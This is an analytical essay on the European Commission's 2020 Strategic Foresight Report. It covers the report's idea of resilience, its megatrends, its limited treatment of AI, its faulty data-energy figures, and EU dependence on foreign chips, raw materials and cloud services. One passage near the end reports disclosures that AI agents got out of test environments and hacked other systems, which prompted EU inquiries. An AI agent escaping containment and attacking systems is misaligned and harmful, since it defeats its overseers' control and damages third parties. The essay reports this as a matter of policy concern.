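# The European Commission's 2020 Strategic Foresight Report: resilience, digital technology and AI

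## How the report came about and what it meant by resilience

On 9 September 2020, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, adopted its first Strategic Foresight Report, *Charting the course towards a more resilient Europe*. Six months into the COVID-19 pandemic in Europe, the Commission used the report to draw first lessons from the crisis and to propose resilience as a new "compass" for EU policy. It also explained how officials would use long-range thinking when preparing EU laws.

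The document is a communication, COM(2020) 493, a type of document in which the Commission sets out its analysis and intentions. It creates no legal duties for member states or companies, and any rule the Commission suggests in it needs separate legislation.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič responsible for foresight when she took office in December 2019, before the pandemic. The Commission cites his mission letter as its mandate for this work. Under Jacques Delors, its President from 1985 to 1995, the Commission had a forward-studies unit called the Cellule de Prospective. The EU institutions later set up a joint network for studying long-term trends, the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS).

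By the time the report came out, COVID-19 had killed almost a million people worldwide, and the EU economy had shrunk by 11.7% in a single quarter. EU leaders had agreed on Next Generation EU, a recovery fund that came to €1.82 trillion together with the EU's seven-year budget. With that spending in mind, the Commission wanted a way to find out whether its policies and recovery strategy were making the EU more resilient.

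### Foresight and its tools

Strategic foresight explores several plausible futures in a structured way to inform decisions now, rather than predicting a single future. The European Commission distinguishes it from modelling, in which analysts use historical data to estimate where a trend is heading, and treats the two as complementary.

Three tools recur in the report. In horizon scanning, analysts collect and share early signs of new developments, partly as a warning system. Scenarios are detailed accounts of different possible futures, and policymakers can test a proposal against each one. Megatrends are long-term forces likely to have a large influence on the future. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, tracked fourteen of them in 2020.

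A full foresight cycle combines these tools and can take up to a year. Analysts diagnose how past developments led to the present, work out where current trends would lead if nobody acted, and describe alternative possibilities. Participants then form shared visions of the future they want and draw up alternative roadmaps with timetables. Finally, policymakers select pathways, attach strategies and partnerships to them, and choose indicators to help them correct course. The Commission wants member states, citizens and civil society to take part in these discussions. The full cycle is a useful standard for judging what the Commission achieved in 2020.

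### Resilience as bouncing forward

The Commission defined resilience as the ability to withstand and cope with challenges and also to go through transitions "in a sustainable, fair, and democratic manner", which is broader than the ordinary sense of recovering from a blow. The transitions were mainly the EU's shifts to a climate-neutral economy and a digital one. The Commission therefore wanted Europe to "bounce forward", coming out of the crisis stronger by pushing those changes harder instead of rebuilding the economy of 2019.

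The Commission's idea of resilience came from the JRC and predates the pandemic. For the definition, the Commission cites a JRC study by Manca, Benczur and Giovannini, *Building a scientific narrative towards a more resilient EU society* (2017). When it discusses bouncing forward and balancing the wellbeing of present and future generations, it cites *Time for transformative resilience* (2020), which the same three researchers wrote with two colleagues about the COVID-19 emergency. The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) still named these two papers and the 2020 report as the source of the definition in EU policy. Giovannini also co-wrote a chapter on measuring sustainability, which the 2020 report cites when it links resilience to measures of wellbeing beyond gross domestic product.

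This definition has goals built into it. A country that absorbed a shock and recovered all its output would still not count as resilient if it had suspended its parliament or dropped its climate target to do so. That is an advantage, since few Europeans would want resilience under an autocracy, even a well-run one. But it also makes resilience hard to distinguish from the success of the Commission's own programme. A delay to that programme counts as a loss of resilience even if it leaves no one more exposed to the next shock.

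The four dimensions show the problem in varying degrees:

- **Social and economic** resilience means coping with economic shocks and carrying through long-term changes in the economy fairly, with support for the most vulnerable people.
- **Geopolitical** resilience means strengthening the EU's global role and its "open strategic autonomy", the aim of staying open to trade while depending less on others for key technologies and supplies.
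- **Green** resilience is about reaching climate neutrality by 2050 while adapting to climate change, reducing pollution and restoring ecosystems.
- **Digital** resilience is about ensuring that life in the digital age preserves and enhances dignity, freedom, equality, security, democracy and other European rights and values.

Only the first of these definitions describes an ability to withstand a shock. The green definition comes close to restating the European Green Deal, the growth and climate strategy the Commission presented in December 2019. The digital one is a list of values, and it covers a hospital's ability to keep working through a cyberattack only under the word "security".

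### From the crisis to the megatrends

The Commission analysed each dimension in the same way. It first described what the crisis had revealed and judged whether COVID-19 had sped up or slowed down the relevant megatrends. It then listed capacities (strengths), vulnerabilities (weaknesses) and opportunities (openings for policy), and finished by saying where foresight could help.

In education, for example, schools and universities had to close, and teaching moved online very quickly. The Commission concluded that a megatrend it calls the diversification of education and learning had accelerated. It counted a strong public education system among Europe's capacities. The vulnerability was that students from disadvantaged backgrounds were less likely to benefit from online lessons. The opportunity was to develop new ways of teaching, including across borders. The report suggested that foresight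 could help identify the skills and patterns of learning that a green and digital economy would need.

The report and its notes describe seven megatrends as accelerating. These concern education, health challenges, inequalities, demographic imbalances, the nature of work, security, and technological change with "hyperconnectivity", the increasingly dense linking of people and devices. One megatrend is described as slowing, the shift of economic and political weight to the East and South, but the European Commission expected it to resume.

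Half a year of data is too little to settle these verdicts about long-term trends. On inequality, the Commission cites a JRC estimate that the share of people at risk of poverty would rise by 4.8 percentage points, or by only 1.7 points once member states' emergency support is included. Governments could apparently offset almost two-thirds of the effect within months. The rise therefore looks more like a severe shock than a lasting change, though it could become one. The same doubt applies to work, where the Commission itself thought that part of the move to teleworking would be temporary. The Commission partly acknowledges the uncertainty by titling its chart of the megatrends "potential impact" and calling the whole analysis preliminary. Its footnotes, however, state without qualification that one megatrend after another "has accelerated".

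### How much foresight the report contains

The report covers the diagnosis and some of the likely evolution from the full foresight cycle, and offers prototype "dashboards" of indicators. It leaves out the middle of the cycle, which consists of alternative futures, shared visions and roadmaps. The Commission reserved full foresight cycles for later editions. It closed its analysis of each dimension with a passage on what foresight can do, which describes work not yet done. For digital technology, including AI, that passage lists questions worth exploring but offers no scenarios.

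The only worked-out set of scenarios concerns climate, and analysts originally produced it to inform the emissions strategy that the EU submitted under the UN climate convention. The first five of the eight scenarios explore different ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by around 80% between 1990 and 2050, and the trade-offs between them. If Europe electrifies more of its energy use, it needs six times today's storage capacity to cope with variable supply. Relying more on hydrogen means generating more electricity to make it. The sixth scenario combines the measures and comes close to a 90% cut. The last two reach net zero, one by emphasizing carbon capture and storage, the other through a more circular economy and changes in diet, travel and heating.

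This is serious work of a kind the rest of the report lacks. But the scenarios, as the Commission describes them, differ only in the mix of measures and habits inside the EU. None describes a world where conditions such as a trade war or a shortage of battery metals work against those choices. A planner needs scenarios of that kind to find out whether a policy is robust.

A full foresight cycle can take a year, and the pandemic had reached Europe only that winter, so a complete exercise on its consequences could hardly have been ready by September. Much of the report is a plan of work. The European Commission undertook to make foresight part of its Better Regulation toolbox, the set of methods its officials use when they prepare and review laws. It proposed shared reference scenarios for stress-testing policy proposals, and it chose three themes to explore next: open strategic autonomy, jobs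 and skills for the green transition, and the links between the green and digital transitions. Within weeks, in November 2020, it kept its promise to launch an EU-wide Foresight Network, which was to bring together national foresight units, think tanks, academia, industry and civil society.

### Reception and "Resilience 2.0"

The first institutional response was positive. In *Foresight for resilience*, written for the European Parliament's research service in October 2020, Eamonn Noonan saw the report as a new phase in the EU's effort to build up its foresight capacity, after crises that had cast doubt on its horizon scanning. He valued the report's attention to links between sectors. Less dependence on critical raw materials, for instance, could serve the green, digital, strategic and economic agendas at once. He thought the dashboards would connect foresight with policy by letting governments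 compare where they are with where they want to be.

Noonan was connected to the report through the Parliament, which had contributed its own maps of risks and of gaps in EU capabilities as "think pieces". The Parliament also wanted to stress that the EU had no instruments at all for some high-impact risks. Noonan's praise is mostly for what the Commission said it would do. Noonan lists scenario development among the techniques that will inform policy but does not ask why the report contains so little of it.

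According to EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs, the 2023 edition drew on a participatory exercise in which the JRC created scenarios describing alternative versions of the EU. The JRC had published scientific reports on the foresight work behind earlier editions, but the European Commission notes that none accompanied the September 2025 edition, the next to appear. The Commission called the 2025 edition "transitional" and promised to use the full range of foresight methods from 2026.

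That edition introduced "Resilience 2.0". The European Commission kept the 2020 definition, including the idea of bouncing forward, but considered that the first report had dealt mainly with the early lessons of the pandemic. It now wanted to move from a mainly reactive approach to preparing for different futures before a crisis arrives. This is less of a break than the label suggests, since the 2020 report had already said that foresight could help to anticipate harmful developments. The subject changed more. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, security is a theme throughout the text, and the Commission ties resilience to "preparedness", the ability to anticipate, prevent, withstand and respond to threats. The new edition also replaces the four dimensions that organised the analysis with a vision of the EU in 2040 and eight areas of action, one of which is technology and research.

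In March 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body for employers, trade unions and civil society, adopted its assessment of the 2025 edition by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. In that assessment, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, the European Economic and Social Committee (2026) welcomed the Commission's report but found it too close to existing political trajectories. The committee wrote that megatrends are essentially extrapolations of existing developments, so an analysis based on them can miss sudden, high-impact change. It asked for a small set of divergent scenarios, for example one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive. It also wanted the Commission to document how it had challenged its own assumptions and how each proposed action had performed under stress.

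The committee has an interest here, since it also asks for a permanent channel for its own views into the Commission's foresight work. The 2025 edition is a little less tame than the criticism implies. In four boxes, the Commission considers possibilities well beyond current policy, such as an OPEC-style cartel for raw materials and the use of data from people's nervous systems to steer their political behaviour. But the committee is right that the 2025 edition does not show how its eight areas of action would hold up if any of this happened.

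The complaint about extrapolation applies less to the 2020 report, which started from a sharp break in trends. The complaint about missing scenarios applies better, but the Commission was announcing a method in 2020 and had had five years to practise it by 2025. The European Economic and Social Committee lists a follow-up from the Commission among the documents on its opinion. Before the opinion, the Commission had already conceded part of the point by calling the 2025 edition transitional and promising to explore alternative scenarios from 2026.

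The 2026 edition is about the future of the EU in a changing world. The Commission invited evidence for it from 11 December 2025 to 22 January 2026. In February 2026, the Norwegian EU-law site Europalov still listed it as in preparation (*Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*).

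## What the report expected of AI and digital technology

The 2020 report contains little about AI. The Commission did not name it in the executive summary, the social and economic chapter or the geopolitical chapter. The closest reference in these sections is a footnote on "infodemics" in the geopolitical chapter, where the Commission attributes floods of unreliable news to human and "non-human" sources. The green chapter names AI once, and nearly all the other material on AI is in the digital chapter and the plans for later foresight work.

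### Where AI appears

The digital chapter opens with hyperconnectivity, which the European Commission expected to keep accelerating. Its list of the technologies involved includes the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections), smart homes, big data and virtual reality, and ends with machine learning and "other increasingly capable Artificial Intelligence technologies". The list treats AI as one of many technologies that connect people and devices. The Commission recognised that AI was improving but did not consider what would follow if it kept improving. It wrote only that digital technologies blur the distinction between humans, machines and nature, with implications "for our own selves".

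The report listed AI and the platform economy among Europe's vulnerabilities because they would change how people work, and it called the balance between jobs destroyed and jobs created by AI and robotics "still unclear". It was more definite about skills, stating that employers already wanted more specialists in AI, high-performance computing and cybersecurity than they could find, and that the gap was growing.

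The single mention in the green chapter is more definite. The Commission classed AI with automation and robotics as trends that can worsen inequality in the labour market, and hoped that jobs from climate policy would counteract this. The two passages are compatible, since a technology can leave the total number of jobs unchanged and still hurt the people whose work it replaces. But the digital chapter does not identify those people, and the green chapter offers no evidence about AI. In its 2025 foresight report, the Commission still expected both higher productivity and disruption, but by then it wanted governments to prepare for "profound shifts" in the labour market with large-scale retraining and lessons in AI literacy.

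In 2020 the Commission hoped AI would help mainly in medicine. It said AI and high-performance computing could speed up the development of treatments, vaccines and diagnostics, predict the spread of diseases and help plan the distribution of medical resources. Its example, the EU-funded consortium Exscalate4CoV, used one of the world's most powerful supercomputers to screen known molecules against the coronavirus, which illustrates computing power more than AI. The Brussels think tank Bruegel had already cautioned, in *Artificial intelligence in the fight against COVID-19* (2020), that results would take time. The Commission gave no timetable, which makes its expectation hard to fault but of little use for planning.

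The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) reported that the number of healthcare AI patents published each year in member states had grown 20-fold between 2016 and 2024, but it called the uptake of AI in healthcare "limited and uneven". One barrier it named was the availability of good data. The 2020 report had identified a similar weakness in the pandemic, when authorities lacked figures on stocks of protective equipment and countries counted infections in different ways.

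The Commission expected AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, notably those on hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The report lists states, criminals and other non-state groups as the attackers but does not mention that they might use AI too.

The Commission wanted its planned exercise on the green and digital transitions to explore how AI could help with both and how this would affect European companies and their supply chains. It also suggested indicators for the vulnerabilities that come with widespread use of AI.

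### Telework, schooling and broadband

Most of the digital evidence in the report concerns more ordinary technology than AI. Over a third of the EU's workforce moved temporarily to telework. Worldwide internet traffic rose by an estimated 10 to 30% and stayed high even as countries relaxed their lockdowns. The European Commission wrote that changes expected to take decades had happened in weeks.

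The report also noted that teleworking parents, especially mothers, had to manage without childcare. Two in five Europeans lacked digital literacy, and the Commission feared that long unemployment would erode people's skills just as employers needed digital ones. Many schools were poorly prepared to teach online, particularly when pupils had disabilities. The Commission thought digital tools could make education more effective and inclusive "when used properly", and it wanted to close the gaps in equipment and internet connections.

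The Commission had mostly expectations about AI, but it had good data on the gap in internet access between rural households and EU households as a whole. In 2019, networks with download speeds of at least 30 megabits per second reached 86% of EU households but only 59% of rural ones. Networks capable of gigabit speeds reached 44% and 20%, respectively. Thirty megabits is enough for several video calls at once, so the rural households without it were probably among those that struggled most when work and school moved into the home.

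### The horizontal framework and the AI Act

The report makes one firm recommendation on AI, that "a horizontal framework on AI is needed" both to respect fundamental rights and to give citizens enough trust to use the technology. A horizontal framework applies one set of rules to all sectors, so AI used in hiring, medicine and policing falls under the same law. The alternative is to amend each sector's rules separately. A horizontal law leaves fewer gaps between sectors and means developers don't face a different definition of AI in each, but its general duties have to fit very different uses.

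In September the Commission was endorsing a policy it had already adopted. Its White Paper on AI of February 2020 had opened a public consultation on possible legislation. In *Next steps on the way to trustworthy AI*, SwissCore, the Swiss liaison office for research in Brussels, described the Commission as already moving towards regulation after it had published a short report on the responses. The sentence also fits oddly in a passage on what foresight can do, because it states a conclusion instead of raising a question about the future.

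The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI outright and places duties on others that it classes as high-risk. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which the 2020 report does not mention. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models...*

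The high-risk duties were central to the original plan. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of those dates is more than seven years after the Commission called for a framework to win citizens' trust.

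### The energy cost of a gigabyte

In a case study headed "Green ICT", the European Commission asked whether Europe's green and digital ambitions always complement each other. It said digital technologies could help to cut global emissions by up to 15%, but their own demand for energy and materials was growing. Every year, people throw away $10 billion worth of gold, platinum and other precious metals in electronic waste. Transferring and storing one gigabyte over the internet, the Commission wrote, uses between 3.1 and 7 kilowatt-hours (kWh), compared with 0.000005 kWh on a local disk.

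High-definition video takes about 3 gigabytes an hour, so at this rate an hour of film would use 9 to 21 kWh. A European household typically uses about 10 kWh a day. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020), estimated that an hour of streaming in 2019 took about 0.077 kWh, including the screen, so the Commission's figures are 120 to 270 times higher. In a like-for-like comparison, using the average Netflix rate of 1.9 gigabytes an hour and leaving out the screen, they are roughly 270 to 620 times too high.

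The IEA wrote its commentary to rebut a widely repeated claim by the Shift Project, a French think tank, that implied an hour of Netflix uses 6.1 kWh of electricity. The Shift Project had confused bits with bytes and published a correction in June 2020. Three months later, the Commission published figures implying that an hour of high-definition video uses even more electricity than the uncorrected claim had implied.

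The Commission took its range from "Carbon and the Cloud" (2017), an advice column by a student, Justin Adamson, in Stanford's alumni magazine, *Stanford Magazine*. Adamson had found the higher figure in a Carnegie Mellon University study and the lower one in an assessment from an energy-efficiency conference. He warned that there was little agreement on the true number, but the Commission left this out. The comparison with a local disk is also uneven. Adamson counted only the power the disk uses while writing data, not the power it draws when idle, but described cloud storage as relying on servers that never switch off, with cooling and redundant copies.

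Better evidence was available the same year. Aslan, Mayers and colleagues (2017), in *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission*, compared 14 studies and found that much of the disagreement came from what each study included and the year of its data. They list an estimate of 7 kWh per gigabyte, apparently the Carnegie Mellon one, as applying to 2008. They estimated that transmitting a gigabyte in 2015 took 0.06 kWh, excluding data centres and users' devices, and found that this figure had halved about every two years since 2000. If the trend continued, it was near 0.01 kWh by the time the Commission wrote its report.

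Some researchers have since rejected energy per gigabyte as a measure. Network equipment draws much of its power whether or not anyone is using it, so a viewer who turns off a film does not save a proportional share of the router's electricity. Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin (2024), in *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume*, therefore dispute the common assumption that twice the data means twice the energy. Guennebaud and Bugeau, in *Energy consumption of data transfer* (2024), argue against using energy per gigabyte to judge how a change in people's internet habits affects consumption.

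In December 2020, the IEA began basing its network estimates on energy per viewing hour. Together with newer data on data centres, this cut its estimate for an hour of streaming from 82 to 36 grams of CO2. Murillo, Hanafy and colleagues (2026), in *Go with the Flow*, still cite the 36 grams, but they object to models that assume fixed energy use per gigabyte. The route the data takes, and the electricity mix along it, can change the result greatly. *A Survey on Energy Consumption and Environmental Impact of Video Streaming* (2024) lists estimates for one hour ranging from the IEA's 36 grams to 77 kilograms.

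The box also contains a smaller error about bitcoin. The Commission put bitcoin mining at 68.11 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, more than Austria's annual consumption, and called this 0.3% of global energy consumption, when it is 0.3% of global electricity consumption. The IEA equates 600 TWh with 2.5% of the world's electricity use, which makes the total about 24,000 TWh and bitcoin's share 0.28%. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so bitcoin's share of all energy would be nearer 0.06%.

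The Commission claimed more broadly that the energy consumption of computing is growing "at an unsustainable rate". The evidence in 2020 contradicted this for data centres. They used about 200 TWh, or around 1% of the world's electricity, and the IEA reported that their demand had been flat since 2015 even though internet traffic had tripled. But the IEA also warned that demand from machine learning and other new technologies might grow faster than efficiency, and this now seems to be happening. The agency's April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, with AI as the most important driver of the growth.

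The Commission's concern has therefore held up better than its figures. It did not mention AI's energy use in the text of the box, although its source for the tech sector's emissions was an essay on AI and climate change from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group.

### AI in the Commission's later documents

By 2025 the European Commission was describing AI as a general-purpose technology with implications for "every domain of human activity". It called AI a "force multiplier" that can put advanced bioweapons and cyber capabilities within reach of people who are neither experts nor governments. It wanted Europe to be able to develop frontier AI (the most capable models) safely, and the EU to assess the risks of misuse, malfunction and "misalignment", in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It recommended a precautionary approach to controversial technologies, including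 superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

None of this is in the 2020 report. Some of these claims are weakly supported. For the force-multiplier claim, the Commission cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that is mainly about AI's potential benefits.

The European Commission's view of cyberattacks changed in stages. The *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025 still described human attackers, who often exploit AI in attacks that blend cybercrime, sabotage and terrorism, and said that authorities need AI-based tools to respond. A year later, the opening paragraph of the *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) listed "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" beside Russian attacks on EU soil, surging energy prices, drought and wildfires. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a series of actions without step-by-step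 instructions. The Commission also has large industrial hopes for AI, and the same document includes a plan for its use in five sectors, from health to defence and space.

The paragraph does not identify the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters noted in a December 2026 article on the Commission's plans to investigate the two companies. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* had reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, which would mean the horizontal framework does not apply to the activity that now alarms the Commission.

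### What was known in September 2020

The Commission cannot fairly be blamed for not foreseeing rogue agents. The most impressive language model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3, was only a few months old. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) recalls that GPT-3 could not properly follow instructions and struggled to rhyme or multiply three-digit numbers. It also quotes von der Leyen saying in 2025 that, when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". EU leaders agreed that budget in July 2020, so her remark is a fair guide to official expectations when the Commission's report came out.

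This excuses a bad forecast, but the report should still have included an alternative, because a best guess of 2050 leaves room for much earlier dates. A short scenario in which AI advanced faster than expected would have taken little work to write, and officials could have used it to test the passages on jobs and cybersecurity.

The Commission had less excuse for neglecting its own scientists. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation* (Craglia et al., 2020), a JRC study of AI in the pandemic, concluded that the crisis had boosted the adoption of AI and the sharing of data, but had also deepened concerns about democracy and social inequality and exposed Europe's vulnerability on data and platforms. One of its cases was contact-tracing apps. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, most EU governments had to change their plans to fit the big technology companies'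 approach to privacy, and 27% of EU citizens felt they lacked digital skills, did not own a smartphone or were unwilling to use such an app.

The European Commission cited this study once, to support a statement about hackers who target medical research. It wrote separately about disinformation, unequal access to technology and data monopolies, but did not connect any of them with AI, although the JRC had done so that same year.

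## Dependence on foreign chips, raw materials and cloud services

The Commission discussed dependence on foreign suppliers mainly in the geopolitical chapter, where it described trade as both a strength and a weakness. It wrote that almost everything the EU imported had alternative sources, with only 1% of import value coming from a sole supplier and half of all products coming from more than 25. But it also wrote that the pandemic had revealed an "overreliance on non-EU suppliers" for critical raw materials, and that Europe relied increasingly on a few outside suppliers for some other goods and components.

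The report's main example of a disruption only partly supports its argument for depending less on foreign suppliers. When factories closed in China and northern Italy, car plants shut down across Europe and lost the equivalent of 12.5% of their 2019 production. Northern Italy is in the EU, so buying from European suppliers would not have spared the car industry.

The Commission tried to reconcile the two sides through the idea of open strategic autonomy. It listed several ways to achieve this: finding more trading partners, bringing production home "where necessary", developing substitutes and building up reserves. These have very different costs, and the Commission offered no rule for choosing among them. According to the Italian think tank IAI, member states also form groups with different understandings of what "openness" entails.

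### Counting suppliers

The supplier figures come from a 2020 blog post, "On ants, dinosaurs, and how to survive a trade apocalypse", which Lucian Cernat and Oscar Guinea wrote for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. The website Encompass describes Cernat as the Commission's Chief Trade Economist, so the Commission was partly citing one of its own officials. A "supplier" here is almost certainly a country, since trade statistics record where goods come from rather than which company made them.

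A count of suppliers is a poor test of dependence because it ignores their size. If one country provides 90% of a product and 24 others share the remaining 10% equally, there are 25 suppliers, but losing the largest would remove 90% of the supply. Economists usually measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the suppliers' shares. The largest supplier adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other 24 together add only 0.0004, so the index is about 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. With 25 suppliers of equal size, it would be 0.04.

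The 1% figure has the same flaw because it counts only complete monopolies. It leaves out a country with 99% of the market.

It is also a share of import value, so it does not capture how much output a factory loses when a part is missing. If a €30,000 car cannot leave the plant without a one-euro chip, the trade statistics still record one euro. *Globalisation Comes to the Rescue*, a 2020 ECIPE paper by Guinea and Forsthuber, mentions a Philips ventilator with 621 crucial components from around the world. Guinea and Forsthuber use it to show, correctly, that no country could make everything itself. The example also shows how one scarce part can stop production. If each component were available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, Philips would have all 621 only about 54% of the time.

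The Commission noted that over two-thirds of EU imports are inputs for European production. It counted this towards the EU's bargaining power, but could equally have listed it as a vulnerability.

Guinea and Forsthuber used better tests of dependence than a simple count. Out of about 9,700 products, they found 112 for which the four largest suppliers were all outside the EU. These made up 1.2% of import value and included none of the medical goods needed against COVID-19. They also listed 424 products for which non-EU countries held more than 80% of the market. China supplied 40% of these products but accounted for only 2% of their value, and the two concluded that relations with the US and Britain might be the bigger risk. However, a manufacturer that needs one of the cheap Chinese products is still exposed if the supply stops.

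### Raw materials and chips

The Commission's evidence on raw materials is more informative than its supplier count because it includes the largest supplier's share. The concentration index is at least the square of that share, whatever the smaller suppliers' shares are.

| Material | Largest supplier to the EU | Share of imports | Minimum index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | China | 48% | 0.23 |
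| Cobalt | Democratic Republic of Congo | 68% | 0.46 |
| Lithium | Chile | 78% | 0.61 |
| Rare earths | China | nearly 100% | nearly 1 |

The index measures how much the EU would lose if the main supplier stopped delivering, but somebody still has to judge how likely that is. On these numbers lithium is a bigger worry than graphite, though few people expect Chile, a democracy that has had a trade agreement with the EU since 2003, to cut off supplies for political reasons.

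The Commission also drew on its 2020 foresight study on critical raw materials, which projected that, if demand is high, Europe's lithium needs would grow 18-fold by 2030 and 60-fold by 2050, largely because of batteries. Demand would grow by about a third every year until 2030, and then by around 6% a year.

The European Commission hoped that "urban mines", meaning metals recovered from waste, could eventually meet a large share of demand for critical raw materials. Europe produces over half its base metals from recycled sources, compared with 19% in the rest of the world. But recycling can't yet meet much of the fast-growing demand for lithium, because recyclers can only recover it from discarded batteries, which were sold when the market was tiny. Until the 2030s, most lithium would have to come from mines. The Commission thought Europe under-used its own deposits, and blamed high costs,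 strict environmental standards and public opposition. It wanted more mining without lower standards, which would not reduce the costs.

The Commission's report supports its claim about chips with a single figure, that only around 10% of the world's microprocessor production is in the EU. The figure comes from an unsigned opinion article in *The Economist* from December 2018. This is weak support for such an important claim, although later official estimates for the chip industry as a whole were close to it. The figure also doesn't show how much other countries depend on Europe. In 2020 the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so factories in Taiwan and South Korea relied on Europe too.

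### The Commission's own count in 2021

Eight months after the foresight report, the Commission's staff published a much more careful analysis, *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021). They started with more than 5,000 products and classed the EU as dependent on a product if it met three conditions:

- The concentration index for imports from outside the EU was above 0.4.
- More than half of member states' imports, including those from one another, came from outside the EU.
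- Imports from outside the EU were worth more than all member states' exports, which stood in for Europe's capacity to produce the good itself.

About 390 products met all three criteria. The staff then kept only those in sensitive areas such as health, energy-intensive industry and electronics, which left 137 products, worth about 6% of imports from outside the EU. Ninety-nine of these were raw materials, processed materials or chemicals. China supplied about half of the 137 products by value, followed by Vietnam and Brazil.

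To find the most vulnerable products, the staff looked for goods whose exporters worldwide were also concentrated, so that the EU would struggle to find another seller. They also compared the prices of imports and European exports, because a difference of 30% or more meant the European version was probably a different good and a poor replacement. Thirty-four products met both criteria, and they made up only 0.6% of import value.

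In *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*, Ulgen calls this the first comprehensive approach to the EU's trade dependencies. It supports both halves of the 2020 argument, since most imports are diversified and a limited number are not. But the totals depend heavily on the method, and a lower threshold would have produced a longer list. The staff chose 0.4, although the European Commission acknowledged that economists already regard 0.25 as high.

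Re-exports can also distort the count. Suppose a trader imports €100 of Asian phones through Rotterdam and resells them to Germany at the same price. If the statistics include both transactions, half of the EU's phone imports appear to come from within the EU, and its exports equal its imports from outside. The phones would then not meet the second and third conditions, even though none of them were made in Europe. In a column in World Commerce Review, economists who updated the method in 2023 with corrected data warn that re-exports can make the number of dependent products look too low or too high.

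Mejean and Rousseaux object that a list of vulnerabilities should consider Europe's existing production capacity and how easily buyers could switch suppliers after a disruption. Export figures are a rough guide to capacity because they leave out what a country makes and uses at home. The published study was also hard to check because the Commission had named only a few of the 34 products, and the MEP Eugen Jurzyca had to ask for the full list (Jurzyca (2021), in *List of 34 particularly vulnerable products*).

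*Should the EU Pursue a Strategic Ginseng Policy?*, from the free-trade think tank ECIPE, also uses the concentration index but counts fewer dependent products, 233 out of more than 9,000 in 2020. They were worth €50 billion, or 1.5% of imports. That small share included Russian oil and gas, and Russia's gas cuts in 2022 helped cause an energy crisis across Europe.

The evidence is mixed on whether EU imports have become more concentrated. The European Commission reported that their concentration had been broadly constant for two decades, and that US imports were about twice as concentrated. Bruegel's *Is Europe failing on import diversification?* finds that concentration rose significantly after 2001 as China's share grew, but that the increase disappears when China is excluded. Bruegel's comparison is more useful here because it identifies the supplier behind the change.

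### Technological sovereignty and the cloud

The 2021 product count covers only goods, so it excludes cloud computing, in which companies rent storage and processing power in someone else's data centres. The staff reviewed cloud services and chips separately and concluded that the EU faced particular challenges in both.

In 2020 the Commission approached these technologies through the conflict between the US and China. The digital chapter describes a "rapidly escalating" technological confrontation that was disrupting digital supply chains and would directly affect the single market. The Commission therefore concluded that the EU needed to strengthen its key digital capacities and pursue "technological sovereignty", which it did not define. The term usually means being able to develop or control important technologies without another power's permission. The Commission also did not explain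 how the confrontation would affect the single market, but a US rule from May 2020 shows one way it could. The rule restricted chipmakers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. Rules like this could restrict European firms that had no part in the dispute.

The Commission called creating a cloud infrastructure "the first step" to making the most of data generated in Europe, because companies and public bodies need somewhere to store and process data before they can pool it. It wanted to follow this with common European data spaces, in which organisations in a sector share data under agreed rules, and eventually a single market for data.

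The chapter is about autonomy, but the Commission gave no figure for Europe's reliance on foreign cloud providers. Its footnote leads to a Eurostat chart on the "degree of dependence on cloud computing". The chart measures how much companies use the cloud, regardless of who owns it, so moving all of a firm's data from an American provider to a French one would not change the result.

The European Commission's 2025 foresight report stated that three American companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. The Commission took the figure from market research by the accounting firm BDO. The report also warned of service disruptions, espionage and economic coercion, and noted that network effects tend to limit competition in digital services.

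The 2020 report does not consider that Europeans might come to depend on renting the most important AI systems from abroad, often through the same foreign clouds. The Commission was worried about foreign buyers acquiring European technology. It cited the EU's rules on screening foreign investment, which already listed AI among the critical technologies that might need protection.

### Targets, laws and cloud projects since 2020

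In March 2021 the Commission set a target for the EU to produce 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030, twice the EU share given in the foresight report. The European Chips Act followed in 2023, with subsidies for factories and research. In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, judged that the Act was very unlikely to be enough to meet the target. The Commission itself forecast that the EU's share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030.

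The auditors cited the plan's limited funding and the Commission's limited control over it. The Commission was responsible for about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion that the plan was supposed to mobilise, while the largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023. The plan also depended on a few big projects, and Intel cancelled one of the biggest, a factory in Magdeburg, in July 2025.

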